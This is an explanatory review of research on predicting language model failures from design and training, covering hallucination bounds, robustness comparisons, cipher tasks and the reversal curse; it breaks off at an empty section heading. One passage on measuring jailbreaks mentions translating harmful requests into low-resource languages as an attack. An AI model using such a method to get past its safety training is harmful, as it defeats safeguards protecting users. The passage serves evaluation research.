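# Predicting a language model's failures from its architecture and training recipe

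## What does it mean to predict a model's failures from how it was built?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its builders decide how it reads its input, what data it learns from and how they correct its behaviour afterwards, and these decisions differ considerably between models. Researchers want to know how well they can use these decisions to predict what a model will get wrong before they test it.

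Imagine two models that both answer 70% of a general test correctly. One goes wrong on misspelled Turkish because its tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces, breaks the misspelled words into fragments that were rare in its training data. The other handles the Turkish but goes wrong when a user pastes in three hundred names and asks for them back in order, because it compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. The average score hides both weaknesses. Researchers have studied both weaknesses in real models. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers and tested them on altered text in five languages, including Turkish. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a fixed-size memory limits how long a string a model can copy.

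A model's failure profile is the pattern of its error rates across kinds of task and input, as opposed to its average score. One simple way to write it down comes from image recognition, where Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, divided the error rate on one kind of input by the error rate overall:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on this kind of input) / (1 − accuracy overall)

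If the first imaginary model gets 60% of the misspelled Turkish wrong, its ratio for that input is 0.60 / 0.30 = 2. The ratio shows where a model fails more than its average, but not how often it fails overall. A model with 2% errors overall and 4% on misspelled Turkish also has a ratio of 2, though few users would notice its errors.

Real models do seem to have distinct failure profiles. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) took wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets, used a language model to name the first major mistake in each, and sorted about 7,000 failures into 17 categories. Among the models compared on one benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite most often left out something the question required and made the fewest formatting errors, while Mixtral 8x22b was more prone to calculation errors. The sorting relies on a language model's judgement, which was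 given only an easy check (a judge model preferred the assigned label to a random alternative 92% of the time). Profiles also overlap. On the 500 calculation problems of *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the right and wrong answers of five models correlated at about 0.38 to 0.65 for each pair, so much of the failure comes from questions that are hard for all the models. *ORCA* attributes the rest to differences in architecture and training, but comparing five models that differ in nearly everything can't establish that, and a model's design may not explain its profile.

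### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D/EEP/SEE/K.

In next-token training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that did. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

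A transformer, the most common kind of language model, is a stack of blocks. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as an attention layer, which gathers information across tokens, followed by a small network that works on each token separately. For each token, the attention layer computes a weight for every other token available to it and mixes in information from each in proportion to its weight.

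Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Post-training is the tuning that follows. It can include instruction tuning (practice at following requests), refusal training, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

A design choice is anything that the builder fixes. The training recipe covers the data, objective, schedule and later tuning, as distinct from the architecture. The main choices and their names are these:

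- Decoder-only model: reads and writes left to right, each token seeing only earlier ones.
- Encoder: a model, or part of one, in which every token can see the whole input.
- Diffusion language model: writes by filling in masked positions over several passes, in any order.
- State space model: carries the past in a fixed-size state that it updates at each token; Mamba is the best known.
- Hybrid model: alternates attention layers with state space or other recurrent layers.
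- Mixture of experts: has a router that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, where a dense model uses its whole network every time.
- Tokenizer: the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens.
- Distillation: training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model.

### Hallucination, robustness and jailbreaks

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that the model's input does not support. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) drew a widely used distinction between factuality, an answer's agreement with facts about the world, and faithfulness, its agreement with the text or instructions the model was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying that the regulator rejected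 it. That summary is neither factual nor faithful. If the article had instead given the wrong year and the summary had corrected it, the summary would be factual but unfaithful. Factuality and faithfulness need separate tests because a model might store facts well but misread its input, or the reverse.

To test factuality, testers usually ask short questions without supporting text and compare the answers with a key. To test faithfulness, they supply a text and check the answer against it. An answer that doesn't match the key may still be correct but worded differently, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. Accuracy also treats wrong answers and abstentions the same. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. One replies "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 3 right by luck, and scores 73 while giving 27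 false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that most leading benchmarks reward this kind of guessing, so a test for hallucination has to report wrong answers and abstentions separately. The term "hallucination rate" also varies in meaning. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses it for the rate of answering where the model should have abstained, which is narrower than the rate of false answers.

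Robustness is how well performance holds when the input changes but its meaning does not, such as when the input has typing errors, a paraphrase, or a different layout. The usual measure is accuracy on the original inputs minus accuracy on the altered ones. A poor model can show a small drop because its original accuracy was already low, so reports should also include accuracy on the altered inputs.

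A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. The standard measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = responses under attack that break the rules / responses under attack that the testers judged

Some models break the rules without being attacked, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) considers the attack success rate alongside the share of unsafe responses to the same requests in their original form. A larger problem is that the success rate depends on who or what judges the responses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword search and 2.7% of the time according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking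 Evaluators* (2026) compares six commonly used evaluators and notes that they define success differently. Success rates from different papers therefore can't be compared as evidence about two architectures. Both models have to be tested with the same attacks, the same number of attempts and the same judge.

### How strong a prediction, and on what evidence

Predicting a failure can mean making one of three claims. The weakest is that the failure is possible, for example that some list is too long for a particular state space model to copy. This is easy to claim, since almost any model fails on some input, but it can be enough to justify a test. A stronger claim is that the model will garble long lists more often than a transformer of the same size and training, which helps a tester decide which model to examine more closely. The strongest claim gives a rate, such as that the model will garble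 8% of the lists that customers actually paste in, and only a reliable rate could replace a test.

The evidence for such claims also comes in three kinds, and they don't support the same claims.

A mathematical limit is a proof that every model of some class must fail on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues give a small example using the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so such a model must give "her mind" the same probability, q, after both. That leaves at most 1 − q for "his mind". The model's chance of error is therefore at least 1 − q on the first sentence and at least q on the second, which averages to at least one half, whatever q is and however much data the model was trained on.

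The proof is as certain as evidence can be, and it covers models that nobody has built yet. But the figure of one half applies to a pair of sentences chosen to expose the weakness, and the proof doesn't show how often such pairs occur in ordinary text. Training may also overcome a weakness that hasn't been proved unavoidable. For example, tokens hide the individual letters in DEEPSEEK, and when DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times to count the Ds, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

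A matched comparison compares models that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one design choice. The fourteen models of Altıntaş and colleagues, for example, differ only in tokenizer, so if their error rates differ by more than chance, the tokenizer is the cause. Matched comparisons are the natural evidence for comparative claims. But somebody has to train every model in the comparison, so the models tend to be small, and an effect found with one size and recipe may shrink or reverse with another.

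An observational study compares existing models. It can cover many of them, including the large ones that people use, and it measures actual failure rates on the inputs it tests, but it can't easily show why the models differ. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) gave models the same limit on output length and counted how often each reached a usable answer to mathematics problems. Three Qwen models did so in 398 of 450 cases (88%), and two DeepSeek models did so in 293 of 300 (98%). The paper describes these results as associations and does not claim that model family caused the difference. Size alone can produce a failure profile. In *FailureScope* (2026), smaller open models failed every word problem in a cluster about people's ages, while the commercial models failed between none and 20% of them. Regression studies try to separate such influences by fitting error rates to many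 design features at once, but the variety of existing models limits how well this works.

### The case of the vision transformers

A dispute about image classifiers shows how much a comparison between architectures depends on matching the models' training. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, each covering a few neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and applies attention to them as if they were tokens. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) reported in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that transformers were more robust to adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to flip the classifier's answer. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found transformers at least as robust as convolutional networks to a broad range of disturbances, provided both were pretrained on enough images. With the smallest training set,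 the transformers did worse than the convolutional networks on corrupted images and on paintings and other renditions of familiar objects, though they still appeared to be more robust to adversarial attacks.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such comparisons used a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters and a transformer with about 86 million, and that the two were trained differently. They paired ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, and trained both until they had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images (76.9% and 76.8%). Then they added features of the transformer's setup to the convolutional network one at a time.

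| Test | ResNet-50, usual set-up | ResNet-50, best borrowed set-up | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack (PGD-100), accuracy | 32.26% | 40.27% | 40.32% |
| Pixel attack (AutoAttack), accuracy | 26.41% | 35.51% | 35.50% |
| Textured patches pasted on the image, accuracy | 19.7% | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| Difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A), accuracy | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| Noise, blur and weather (ImageNet-C), error score, lower is better | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
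| Textures replaced (Stylized-ImageNet), accuracy | 8.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

The transformer lost its advantage under adversarial attack, and its advantage on unfamiliar images shrank but did not disappear. A ResNet-50 distilled from DeiT-S still reached only 5.2% accuracy on the difficult photographs. Bai and colleagues concluded that attention itself was the source of the remaining advantage.

The table does not fully support the usual summary, that equal training recipes removed the transformer's advantage under attack. The summary is right for the pasted patches, where a way of cutting and mixing the training images closed the gap. But under the pixel attacks, the transformer's optimiser made the convolutional network's training collapse, and the transformer's image-mixing methods made it unstable. A different activation function, the small formula applied to each number between layers,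 closed the gap instead. Because the activation function is part of the architecture, the result shows that convolution was not the cause of the gap, but not that architecture is irrelevant.

About a year later, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) overturned the conclusion about attention. The team, which included two of the same researchers, trained every model in its main comparison with DeiT's own recipe. They changed the convolutional network by cutting the image into patches at the input, enlarging the filters and removing some of the layers in between. The new network had no attention, yet it beat DeiT-S on replaced textures (18.6% against 16.2%) and sketches (33.0% against 29.1%), and did slightly better on corrupted images. The transformer's remaining advantage therefore did come from its architecture, but from parts that had accompanied attention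 and that a convolutional network could adopt.

Others disputed what a fair match is. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) argued that a common training recipe can handicap one architecture, and compared each model as its own designers had trained it. They found no clear winner between transformers and recent convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt, which borrows much of its design from transformers. Shao and colleagues used the same kind of match in a later version of their paper and still found transformers more robust to adversarial attacks than convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt. Using a common recipe isolates the effect of architecture under that recipe, while comparing each model at its best is closer to what a user would get.

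Models with similar average scores can also behave differently. Vishniakov and colleagues compared a transformer and a ConvNeXt that both scored 85.5% on ordinary images. Their robustness was similar on average, but the transformer relied more on shape and less on texture, and the ConvNeXt did better on synthetic images.

Later work has examined individual components rather than whole model families. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) studied random pixel noise using all three kinds of evidence: a survey of 1,174 existing models, controlled training runs and proofs. One proof concerns pooling, the step that merges neighbouring values into one. Averaging the values lets independent noise cancel, while taking the maximum favours whichever value the noise has pushed up. In matched runs of ResNet-50, averaging beat the maximum on noisy test images for all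 five datasets. The gain ranged from 15.8 percentage points on aircraft to 0.7 on birds, and the birds result is within the variation between runs. Even a proven mechanism and closely matched runs therefore gave the direction of the effect but not its size.

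## Which errors follow from learning to predict the next word?

Nearly all current language models are first trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. If this training causes weaknesses of its own, a tester can predict some of a model's failures without knowing anything else about its design. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for such weaknesses with a method from cognitive science. The method is to ask what problem a system developed to solve, then work out where it should do well or badly. They give the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which relies much less on buried seeds.

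For a language model, the problem is to predict the next word of Internet text, or "autoregression" in the technical vocabulary. McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from this. All of them concern tasks with a single correct answer, where probability ought not to matter:

- Task probability: a model will do better on a task that is common in its training text than on an equally complex task that is rare there.
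- Output probability: a model will do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.
- Input probability: a model will sometimes do better when the input is a likely piece of text, but this effect will be weaker.

### The cipher example

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on online forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers, and it is over 100 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 12. Anyone who knows the rule can decode both equally well. GPT-4 correctly decoded a rot-13 message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When given the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

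The wrong answer is fluent English, as the argument about output probability would lead one to expect. By Bayes' rule, the best output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well a candidate answer fits the ciphertext, and the second is how likely the candidate is as a piece of text. If a model could decode the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every answer but one, and the second would have no effect. But suppose it decodes the cipher imperfectly, and the fit is 0.9 for the correct but odd sentence and 0.05 for a wrong but ordinary one. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times as likely as text, multiplying the factors gives relative scores of 0.9 for the correct sentence and 5 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer is more probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it computed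 these two factors, not that it actually does so.

The prediction about inputs is based instead on how often they appear in the training data. The enciphered form of "time" probably appears more often than that of "emit", so a model may handle it better. The predicted effect is weaker because only some tasks depend on experience with particular inputs.

To test the predictions, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to get a third, still less likely set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" before the shuffling. GPT-4's accuracy moved in the predicted direction each time:

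| Task | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | 51% (likely output) | 13% (unlikely output) |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% (likely output) | 53% (unlikely output) |
| Encoding in rot-13 | 21% (likely input) | 11% (unlikely input) |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% (common variant) | 23% (rare variant) |

The trouble with ciphers doesn't seem to come from tokens hiding individual letters. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that its tokenizer treats as single tokens, and the researchers matched their sentence sets for length in tokens.

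These scores come from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that answered without special prompting for step-by-step reasoning, so they are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. McCoy and colleagues argued only that some cases would be harder than others, not that language models couldn't do the tasks. The important question is therefore whether this gap in difficulty persists in better models.

Sensitivity to how likely the output is persisted in o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely outputs to 92% for the most likely. o1 also tended to use more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

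On the original tests, o1 no longer did much worse on rare variants of a task than on common ones, perhaps because the tests had become too easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. On acronyms, it scored 100% when joining the first letters of the words and 99.9% when joining the second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters, a difference that a test of accuracy alone would miss.

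Cipher tests from 2025 and 2026 give less direct evidence. In one condition of *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), with a shift of 12, GPT-4o got 36% of natural texts and 20% of random ones exactly right. In *CipherBank* (2025), all the models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, often made mistakes on names, which are hard to guess from context. *Rashid* (2026) used harder ciphers, which swap letters without a regular shift. GPT-5.1 consistently guessed that the hidden language was English when it was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. That fits the argument, since P(output) should dominate when the ciphertext provides little information, but a human codebreaker with no other clue might well guess English too. None of these tests measures how large the effect is in the models of late 2026.

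### Why true training text still produces false statements

A model could in principle work out the answer to a cipher, but not a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

Errors in the training text cause some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining would produce false statements even if the text contained none. Their proof links writing statements to judging them. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now use the language model as a judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the judge's exam consists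 of statements from the kind of text the model learned from, and the other half consists of random false ones. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of real text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people's birthdays come up equally often in some body of text. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 false ones, so there are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. The model was trained on 80 of the birthdays and gives each of those statements a probability of 1/100. It has no information about the other 20 people, so it spreads the remaining 20% of the probability evenly over their 7,300 possible birthdays, at 1/36,500 each.

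The threshold is 1/36,400, so the judge accepts the 80 birthdays the model has read and rejects everything else. It is wrong only about the other 20 true birthdays, which make up a fifth of the true half of the exam, or 10% of the whole. The model is calibrated, with δ = 0, because 80% of real text and 80% of its own output lie above the threshold. The bound is 2 × 10% − 100/36,400, or 19.7%. The model's actual rate of false birthdays is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

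The general proof uses the same reasoning. A calibrated model must put as much probability below the threshold as real text has there. Valid statements below the threshold can account for very little of it, since each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors. If the model gives a false statement a probability above the threshold, it writes that statement more than twice as often as the statement appears in the exam, so the factor of two still holds.

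The model in the example could avoid all errors by assigning all its probability to the 80 known birthdays. Then δ would be 20%, and the bound would fall below zero. But the training penalty, −log p, grows without limit as p approaches zero, so this model would receive a very large penalty on new text that mentioned any of the other 20 people. The training objective therefore favours calibration, and a calibrated model will state false birthdays.

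### Facts that appear only once

Statisticians can estimate the share of facts that a real training set leaves out, even though nobody can count them. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. Suppose ten birthday statements mention Ada four times, Ben three times, and Cem, Dina and Eli once each. Three of the ten statements are about people mentioned only once, so there is roughly a 30% chance that the next statement will be about someone new.

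The best-known result from Kalai and colleagues follows from this. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false answers on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The rule doesn't mean the model will get Cem's birthday wrong. Facts that appear only once matter because their share indicates how much the text has probably left out.

The exact bound is weaker than the rule of thumb. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that appeared in *Nature*, state it for facts that have one correct answer and no pattern. With s for the share of one-offs and N for the number of training examples, a birthday question gives

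error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. For a calibrated model and s = 20%, the guaranteed error rate is 18.0% with 100 million examples and 7.7% with one million. With 10,000 examples the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. The theorem also gives a calibrated method whose error rate, with 100 million examples, is at most 20.1%, so the rule of thumb is close to exact for large training sets.

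Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained simple models, each on 10,000 film records, to predict each word from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once went from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0 to about 50%. Calibration also worsened, so hallucination rising half as fast as the share is compatible with the bound. But predicting the error rate from the share alone would have greatly overestimated it.

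They also deliberately worsened calibration in T5-Small, a small transformer fine-tuned on invented biographies, by repeating 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training. Hallucination fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions held steady, though it would have kept improving with ordinary training. The result supports the claim that calibration and hallucination are linked, at least for small models and artificial facts.

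### Benchmarks that reward guessing

The bound applies to pretrained models. Developers then tune these models, partly to stop them from making false statements, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks that reward guessing work against this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

Their comparison of two OpenAI models shows that such scoring can hide a large difference in error rates. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

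*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the scoring rule in the question to discourage guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which answering has a positive expected score. For t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, since its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one that is 70% sure should abstain, since answering would have an expected score of −0.2.

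Kalai and colleagues tested a simple fix for hallucination on four leading models, in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. For GPT-5, the fix cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% but also cut correct ones from 49% to 42%, so it would look worse in a ranking by accuracy. With a penalty of 1 point per error stated in the question, the fix raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

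The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a useful fix, but not how much developers actually let such scores guide their training. GPT-5-mini was released after o4-mini, when the leaderboards were much the same, yet it abstains far more often, so the incentive can't be decisive.

### Objections to the statistical argument

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, introduced an earlier form of the bound. *Innovation* (2026) objects that the 2024 paper defines a fact as whatever the source of the training documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia lacks, even if it was true. The 2025 version largely avoids this problem because it allows any division of statements into valid and false, and requires only that the training text contain no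 false ones.

Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, but the bound doesn't explain them as well. Publications tend to appear many times, on personal pages, in databases and in other papers' reference lists, so the share that appears only once in the training data should be low. Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound is only a minimum, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. This reply is consistent, but it means that a low share of one-offs doesn't predict a low error rate. A tester can therefore use the bound to anticipate errors about obscure birthdays, but not to conclude that a model's references are reliable.

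Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain, although others have read their argument as proof that it is inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated in the sense of the theorem, and so would any tuned model that had learned to abstain reliably. The bound therefore gives a minimum error rate for a released model only if someone has measured δ after tuning.

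### The same prediction for nearly every model

Reasoning from the training objective is one of the few methods that can predict a model's failures before they are observed. McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions this way and then found the failures. Hallucination was already well known when Kalai and colleagues explained it, but their argument predicts that a pretrained model should make errors on one-off details and rarely on the capitals of countries. Testers can use both arguments to choose difficult cases, such as rare variants of common tasks and tasks whose correct answers are unlikely text.

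But the tester would choose the same cases for nearly every model. McCoy and colleagues compared likely with unlikely cases inside each model, and every model they tested had learned next-word prediction, so their experiments can't show that a model with another objective would behave differently. Kalai and colleagues' theorem applies even more broadly, to any model fitted to the distribution of text, including one that doesn't write from left to right. By contrast, the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" may fail to answer when asked about B, might depend on reading direction.

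Models that share the objective also differ enormously in how often they hallucinate. The scores that Kalai and colleagues report for SimpleQA, from runs in February 2026, imply these rates:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers at almost the same rate, though one answered nearly everything and the other abstained on a third of the questions. The researchers used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison, but differences in settings are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Models differed even more in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, which asked 57 models about 200 invented microbe names and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer.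 The share of invented microbes that a model classified as if they were real ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models share a training objective, so a difference this large must come from their data, size, architecture or later tuning.

A model's architecture may affect whether repeating training examples reduces hallucination. Miao and Kearns found that repeating examples at the end of training reduced hallucination in two sizes of T5, which processes input with an encoder and generates text with a decoder, but increased it in two sizes of GPT-2, a decoder-only model. Repeating them at the start reduced hallucination by 8–10% in GPT-2 and had little or no effect on it in T5. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two kinds of attention absorb repeated data differently. But T5 and GPT-2 were also pretrained on different data with different objectives, so architecture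 is only one possible cause.

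## Do encoders and diffusion models fail differently from left-to-right models?

To separate the effects of next-token prediction from those of language modelling in general, researchers have to study models that learned some other way. The two main kinds are encoders and diffusion language models, which learn by filling gaps in text and can use the text on either side of a gap.

### Three training objectives

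Next-token training on the sentence "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time", about an invented director, trains a model to predict the film from the name but never the reverse, because the film comes later in the sentence.

An encoder such as BERT learns by masked-token prediction. The training program hides a fixed share of the tokens, often 15% to 30%, and the encoder predicts each hidden token from those still visible. When a sentence links a film to a name, the hidden tokens are sometimes in the film's title and sometimes in the name, so the encoder is trained to predict each from the other.

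A diffusion language model also learns to fill gaps, but the share of hidden tokens varies at random between none and all. Because its training includes completely blank passages, it can write a reply by starting with every position masked and filling in some of them at each step. The penalty for a wrong guess has the same form under all three objectives (diffusion training also weights it), and the main difference is what the model can see when it guesses:

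next-token training: −log p(token | earlier tokens)

masked and diffusion training: −log p(token | visible tokens on both sides)

Each training objective suggests a weakness. A left-to-right model should have trouble recalling a fact in the reverse of the order it read. An encoder mostly practices filling small gaps in nearly complete text, so it should be good at judging finished text but poor at writing it.

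A diffusion model should recall facts in either order, but its replies may be incoherent. At each step it predicts every empty position separately, so if it fills two at once, it could put the "New" of New York next to the "Angeles" of Los Angeles. Even if it fills one position at a time, it may by chance choose a bad word near the end of a reply. It then has to make the earlier text lead up to that word, because standard diffusion models can't change a word once they have filled it in.

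### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction about left-to-right models in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. After learning facts with the description first, such as "The composer of Abyssal Melodies is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. For facts with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in the other. It gave the correct name no more probability than a random one, so it had not learned the reverse even weakly. Including other facts in both orders in the training data didn't help.

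The failure concerns what a model can recall from its weights. When the fact is in the prompt, GPT-4 can reverse it easily.

The evidence from real facts is less direct. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues didn't know the order in which the training text presented these facts, and GPT-4's later tuning may have made it less likely to discuss private individuals. The original Llama models, which had no such tuning, were also better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

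All these models wrote from left to right, so the experiments couldn't show that the objective was the cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) provided the first comparison between objectives. GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none. But the two models also differ in other ways.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, made a closer comparison. They fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and three left-to-right models on facts in one direction, then asked about them in the other. The accuracies on the reversed questions were:

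| Facts in training | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Dream-7B (diffusion) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 48.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Child to parent | 43.7% | 54.0% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| General facts (T-REx) | 81.5% | 35.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Dream and Qwen2.5 are the most informative pair, because Dream is Qwen2.5 retrained as a diffusion model. Dream learned the parent-to-child facts less well in the trained direction (62.0% against 89.9%), so its lead on reversed questions doesn't come from learning the facts better. The comparison is imperfect because the two models had different instruction tuning. Qwen3.5, a newer model built for reasoning, did no better than Qwen2.5, so the problem had not disappeared from left-to-right models by early 2026.

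### Why filling gaps helps

The gap-filling objective does not fully explain this result. Hiding A in "A is B" trains a model to recover A when B comes after A. The reversed question puts B before A, an order the model was not trained on.

Jeon and colleagues worked out the missing step for a model with a single attention layer. When the model fills a gap, a visible word B adds this amount to the score for the answer A:

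α × Y(A,B)

Y(A,B) measures how strongly B predicts A, regardless of B's position. The attention weight α measures how much the prediction at the gap draws on B's position. Training a model to fill the gap in "___ is B" with A increases Y(A,B), and the model can reuse that association to answer a reversed question as long as attention still reaches B. Next-token training on "A is B" increases Y(B,A), which measures how strongly A predicts B and doesn't help the model recover A from B.

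As this account implies, the result also depends on how the model represents word order. With ten-token sequences, one-layer diffusion models that added position to each token's representation scored 11.5% on reversed questions. Those that used position only when computing attention scored 43.1% or 99.8%, depending on the method. All of them scored above 98% in the trained direction. A tester who knew only that a model was a diffusion model could not predict this difference.

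Developers can also reduce the reversal curse without giving up left-to-right generation. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained the decoder-only model Gemma-3 4B on sentences with gaps, each followed by the complete sentence. The model then answered 45.0% of reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly, compared with almost none after ordinary next-token training. BERT reached 86.4%. Both models scored 0% when the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, instead trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once in reverse with names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

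Gap-filling seems to help models recall a fact in both directions by training each direction separately, rather than by teaching them that one implies the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart, as if the models had stored two facts. This is compatible with the one-layer theory, in which Y(A,B) and Y(B,A) are separate numbers and gap-filling trains both.

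The reversal curse is a good example of a failure that follows from the training objective. But to predict it for a particular model, a tester needs to know whether the builder used reversed or gapped text, and in which order the training data stated the fact.

### Encoders and decoders trained alike

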